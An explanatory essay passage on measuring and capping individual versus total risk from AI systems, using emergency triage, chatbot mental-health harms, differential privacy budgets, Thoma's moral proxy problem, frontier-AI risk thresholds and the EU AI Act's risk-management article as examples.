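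A triage system decides the order in which an emergency department treats its patients. Its unit of harm can be the chance that a patient dies or suffers lasting damage while waiting. In an invented example, seven patients arrive together and one doctor is free. Patient X's risk grows by 3 in 1,000 per hour of waiting, and X needs three hours of treatment. For each of the other six, the risk grows by 0.5 in 1,000 per hour and treatment takes 15 minutes.

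| Rule | X's place in the order | Risk to X | Highest risk to anyone else | Expected cases of harm per 1,000 such evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize total risk | Last | 4.5 in 1,000 | 0.6 in 1,000 | 6.4 |
| Minimize total risk, with a cap of 2.5 in 1,000 | Fourth | 2.3 in 1,000 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 8.6 |
| Treat the most urgent patient first | First | None | 2.1 in 1,000 | 10.9 |

A system that minimizes total risk leaves the sickest patient, X, until last, because treating X makes everyone behind X wait three hours. The per-person cap halves X's risk and adds about two cases of harm per 1,000 evenings. The ICRP's reason for exempting patients from dose limits doesn't apply here, since X would be waiting for other people's benefit. On a busier evening there might be no order that keeps everyone within the cap, and the system would have to call for another doctor.

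A chatbot can contribute to many kinds of harm, such as a suicide, a deepening delusion, dependence on the chatbot or a bad medical decision. *AI Harmonics* (2025) compares AI harms by severity and by how concentrated they are among the groups affected. A severity ranking can show which of two harms is worse, but adding harms together requires knowing how many of the lesser harm equal one of the greater. Health economists could express some of these harms as lost years of healthy life, much as detriment combines different diseases, but a withdrawn friendship is harder to convert into such years.

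The lack of a common unit for comparing harms is mainly a problem for optimization. With caps, a designer could set one limit on each user's added risk of suicide and another on their added risk of psychosis without deciding how the two compare.

### How harm depends on exposure

Unlike radiation protection, the triage system doesn't need the assumption that harm is proportional to exposure. It adds up probabilities of harm, and their sum is the expected number of cases however harm depends on waiting. If X's risk doubled after the first hour, the system would add X's new probability to the others as before. Proportionality matters only when a designer counts exposure, such as hours waited or messages sent, instead of harm.

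The system needs to know how each patient's risk grows, and its estimates can be systematically wrong. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that algorithms trained on past healthcare costs underestimated how ill Black patients were. A triage system with that fault could keep everyone within the cap by its own estimates while some Black patients waited at twice the permitted risk.

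For chatbots, the relation between use and harm is mostly unknown, and harm may not always rise with use. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. Suppose the net harm from $x$ hours of use a day is $x^2 - 2x$ in some unit, with negative numbers meaning a benefit. If two people each use the chatbot for an hour, both are better off, and their total net harm is −2. If one uses it for two hours and the other not at all, the total hours are the same but the total net harm is zero. Someone who uses it for three hours a day has a net harm of 3. Under such a curve, keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" would remove most of the benefit.

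Average use is a poor measure of harm. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. If chatbots harm people who use them for hours, that small group matters more than the average.

Most experiments on the effects of AI test a single task over a short time, which Parikh and colleagues compare to studying diet by measuring one meal. They outline a 12-month study of adolescents with no history of depression that would record their chatbot use and count how many became depressed. Even this study would be hard to interpret. Adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support, and companies update the chatbot during the study, so the kind of exposure changes, whereas a dosimeter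 measures the same kind of radiation all year.

### Finding the people at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis. The technology newsletter Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
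|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. More importantly, the estimates count ChatGPT users in distress, many of whom would be in distress without it. A cap on individual risk would have to apply to the risk the chatbot adds for each person. That amount may be negative for some users, such as those it persuaded to call a crisis line.

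OpenAI's measurements of its own replies don't provide the missing figure either. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the model introduced in 2025 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the error rate in ordinary use is different. An unsuitable reply also doesn't necessarily cause an injury. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

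The rate per conversation also understates the risk to frequent users. If one in 100 conversations with people in crisis goes badly wrong, someone who has 50 such conversations has about a 40% chance of at least one that does.

To cap such a person's risk, the chatbot first has to detect that the person is in crisis. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. If the company then restricted what flagged users could discuss, most of the people it restricted wouldn't have needed it. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

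Detection can also come too late. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, describes tests with more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that linked accounts can take hours to activate alerts, so most of the tests may have ended too early. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. If so, alerts depended on an accumulated history and could come too late for a teenager in acute danger.

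### Keeping a running total

A hospital already has a record for each patient and could add to it the risk that each wait imposed. A chronically ill patient who had borne a lot of risk that year could then move forward in the queue.

Chatbots have recently gained something like such a record. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases.

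Unlike a dose record, these notes describe the user's state, not how much risk the chatbot has added. They also expire and cover only one company, so someone who uses chatbots from three companies may have three separate histories, like a worker who moves between plants without a dose record. Sharing the notes between companies would fix that, but it would also spread some of the most sensitive information people type.

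People who don't use AI have no account to attach a record to. Parikh and colleagues call these people's exposure "ambient" because an algorithm may decide an insurance claim or a place in a waiting room for someone who has never opened a chatbot. Most data on AI use come from the platforms and leave such people out. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

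Public monitoring of AI incidents doesn't fill the gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that existing frameworks assess incidents one at a time. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining several. By contrast, the European Union's digital resilience rules for finance require firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

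*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments should also cover harms that build up through repeated use. For instance, constant reassurance from a chatbot might gradually weaken someone's judgment without any single harmful event. The paper treats such mechanisms as possible harms that still need investigation.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates harm from the amount of use. In its case study on conversational AI and self-harm, total harm rose while harm per use fell. For example, if use triples and harm per use halves, total harm rises by half. Neither total harm nor harm per use shows whether the harm keeps falling on the same people.

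### Privacy budgets

One field of computer science already keeps a working running total for each person. Differential privacy protects people whose data go into a published statistic or a trained AI model, by adding random noise to the computation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A computation $M$ has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

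$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S],$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including a person's data raises the chance of any result by about a tenth at most. Losses from successive computations add up, so losses of 0.1 and 0.3 come to at most 0.4. In radiation protection, adding doses depends on LNT, whereas this addition is a mathematical theorem.

Analysts often choose their next computation after seeing the last result, so the total privacy loss isn't known in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes an odometer that keeps a running upper bound on the loss, and a filter that stops the series before the loss exceeds a fixed budget. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2021) describes a filter that tracks each person's loss separately. When someone's budget runs out,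 the filter excludes that person's data and the computations continue with everyone else's.

Suppose a hospital publishes the total number of days its patients spent in bed each month, counting at most ten days per patient. It adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20 days, so a patient who contributed $x$ days has a loss of $x/20$. Every patient has a budget of 1.

| Patient | Days contributed each month | Loss each month | Months before the budget runs out |
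|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

If the hospital assumed the worst-case loss for everyone, each month would add 0.5 to every patient's total, and publication would have to stop after two months. If it tracks each patient's loss separately, the filter drops Ana's data from the third month on and publication continues. Ana's total loss can never exceed 1. If an insurer using the published figures would have a 1% chance of rejecting her when her data are left out, that chance is at most about 2.7% when they are included.

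The protection makes the totals too low from the third month on, because they leave out the sickest patients. The hospital also can't publish a list of the excluded patients, since being on it would reveal a long stay.

Later work applied individual accounts to neural network training. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), Yu, Kamath and colleagues found that most people's privacy losses were smaller than the worst-case bound, but that groups for whom the model was less accurate tended to have larger losses. Individual accounts can therefore show who bears the most risk, as a breakdown of collective dose does.

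Physical harm is much harder to account for than privacy loss. The privacy system adds the noise itself, so it can calculate how much privacy each person loses from the computation, while a chatbot company would have to estimate how much a conversation changed someone's risk of suicide. The privacy bound also holds no matter what else an attacker knows, so it doesn't require studying how exposure leads to harm.

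Most importantly, the filter can protect Ana by leaving her data out, but a triage system can't protect a patient by removing them from the queue. A chatbot that stopped answering users whose "harm budget" had run out might leave them without help when they most needed it. The nearest equivalent to leaving data out would be for the chatbot to change how it responds or bring in a person.

A privacy budget, like a dose constraint, covers only one source. If the hospital and an insurer each allow Ana a loss of 1, her total can reach 2. Somebody also has to choose the budget. The US Census Bureau allowed a loss of 17.14 for the person-level part of its 2020 census redistricting data, compared with Ana's 1. By itself, that bound would let one person's data multiply the chance of a result by about 28 million, so measuring privacy loss precisely doesn't guarantee a strict cap.

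### Whom the system acts for

The right number also depends on whose decision the AI system is making. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A system that can't be morally responsible for its own choices acts on behalf of people, who may be individuals, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or those who control many systems at once, such as designers and regulators.

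In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral system chooses the second, because the expected number saved is 1.5. Many people facing this choice only once would take the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral.

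A designer who settles 100 such cases at once chooses between saving 100 people for certain and a gamble that saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Refusing that gamble would seem unreasonably cautious. Thoma concludes that a system acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, while one acting for an individual may sometimes need to be risk-averse.

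The closer the options are in the expected number of people saved, the more cases the designer needs. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, so the expected number saved is 1.02. Over 100 cases, the gamble would still save fewer people than the safe choice about 46% of the time. Bringing that chance down to 1% would take roughly 27,000 cases. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might reach that number, but one rescue center wouldn't.

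The argument also assumes that the cases are independent. If one faulty model produced all the probability estimates, the gambles could fail together, and repetition would offer little protection.

Thoma's problem affects whether an AI system's objective starts from total risk or individual risk. A designer facing millions of decisions has good reason to start from total risk, but then needs a per-person cap because a low total can hide a very high risk to one person. A system that acts for its user starts from that user's risk and needs another rule to make it count the risk to everyone else.

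However, a cap differs from risk aversion. In Thoma's second example, a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing both people in another car. Over 100,000 cases, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. A cap of 0.2% per person forbids staying in the lane, and minimizing total risk also favors changing lanes, which is the option the designer prefers.

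Letting individuals choose respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and Thoma notes that owners may feel responsible for what their machines do. But if many owners choose caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. Leaving the choice to designers avoids those deaths but gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma argues that a designer has to frame each decision from one perspective or the other.

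Some of these decisions could be assigned according to who bears the risk. People could choose for themselves when only they are at risk, as patients do, and a public authority could set the caps on risk to others. The authority would set the caps for a triage system, because the system acts for everyone in the waiting room. Chatbots are harder to assign. The user is usually the person at risk, which favors letting the user choose, but a user in a psychotic episode may be less able than anyone else to judge that risk.

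### Thresholds for society

In AI governance, numerical thresholds mostly concern society as a whole. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on how likely and how severe the harm is. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

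Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind of threshold, but they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk. This approach resembles radiation protection, where an authority derives a measurable limit from a judgment about risk, but the link from a model's capabilities to deaths is far less certain than the link from radiation dose to cancer.

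One precedent they cite, the British bound for members of the public, does protect individuals. Their examples for AI concern events, which makes sense for catastrophic risks. They imagine a company whose release of a model adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If such a weapon would kill a million people at random among the world's 8 billion, an added chance of 1 in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths. Yet each person's risk rises by only 1 in 80 million, which no plausible individual cap would forbid. A threshold for society works better in this case, but it works poorly for a chatbot that may badly harm a few of its users, because their risk barely affects the total.

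The British version of ALARA has also reached AI. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define the risk of using a model as the expected impact of its outputs,

$$R_m = \sum_s \sum_o \Pr(s)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,I(s,o),$$

written here for a finite number of cases, where $s$ is the true situation, $o$ the model's output and $I$ the impact of that output in that situation. Their example is an image classifier that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. A human inspector costs £350 per image and, for the sake of the example, never makes a mistake. In tests, the classifier called 2 of 64 cracked welds sound.

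The classifier has about a 4.4% chance of missing a crack, allowing for the small number of tests. A missed crack costs about £49,000 on average, so relying on the classifier for a cracked weld adds about £2,150 in expected failure costs. That is much more than the inspector's £350 fee, but most welds may be sound, and for those the classifier saves nearly the whole fee. Di Francesco and colleagues also consider a hybrid in which an inspector checks only the images that the classifier marks as serious defects. If cracks are the only defects, the hybrid is cheaper than inspecting everything when more than 87.2% of welds are sound.

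Di Francesco and colleagues put a price on every outcome, including failures, so their method can optimize in a common unit and has a clear stopping point. The formula has no term for the risk to a particular person working beside a pressure vessel, so an operator would need a separate cap to protect that worker.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) does consider how risk is shared. Porter and colleagues count a system as ethically acceptable if no one affected could reasonably object to its use, and they require benefits and remaining risks to be distributed equitably. This is close to the contractualist case for caps, and they apply it to an imaginary robotaxi service. They intend it to guide human judgment, not to run as an algorithm, and the principle itself does not give designers a number to program.

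The European Union's AI Act also prompted a dispute about the word "reasonable". The European Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can always add one more safety measure. The same phrase had already caused trouble in medical device regulation, where the Commission had ruled out economic considerations. Some consultants responded by advising manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The NRC similarly complains that nobody knows where to stop under ALARA.

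The European Parliament wanted remaining risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", a change that Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported. The final law, adopted in 2024, omits "reasonably" and, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 still uses the word elsewhere, to limit its scope to risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

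Emergency triage systems are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 9 covers the software that decides when patient X sees a doctor. Article 9 requires the developer to consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups, but it sets no maximum risk for any one patient. A developer could therefore judge the total risk acceptable even if the software puts X last in the queue.
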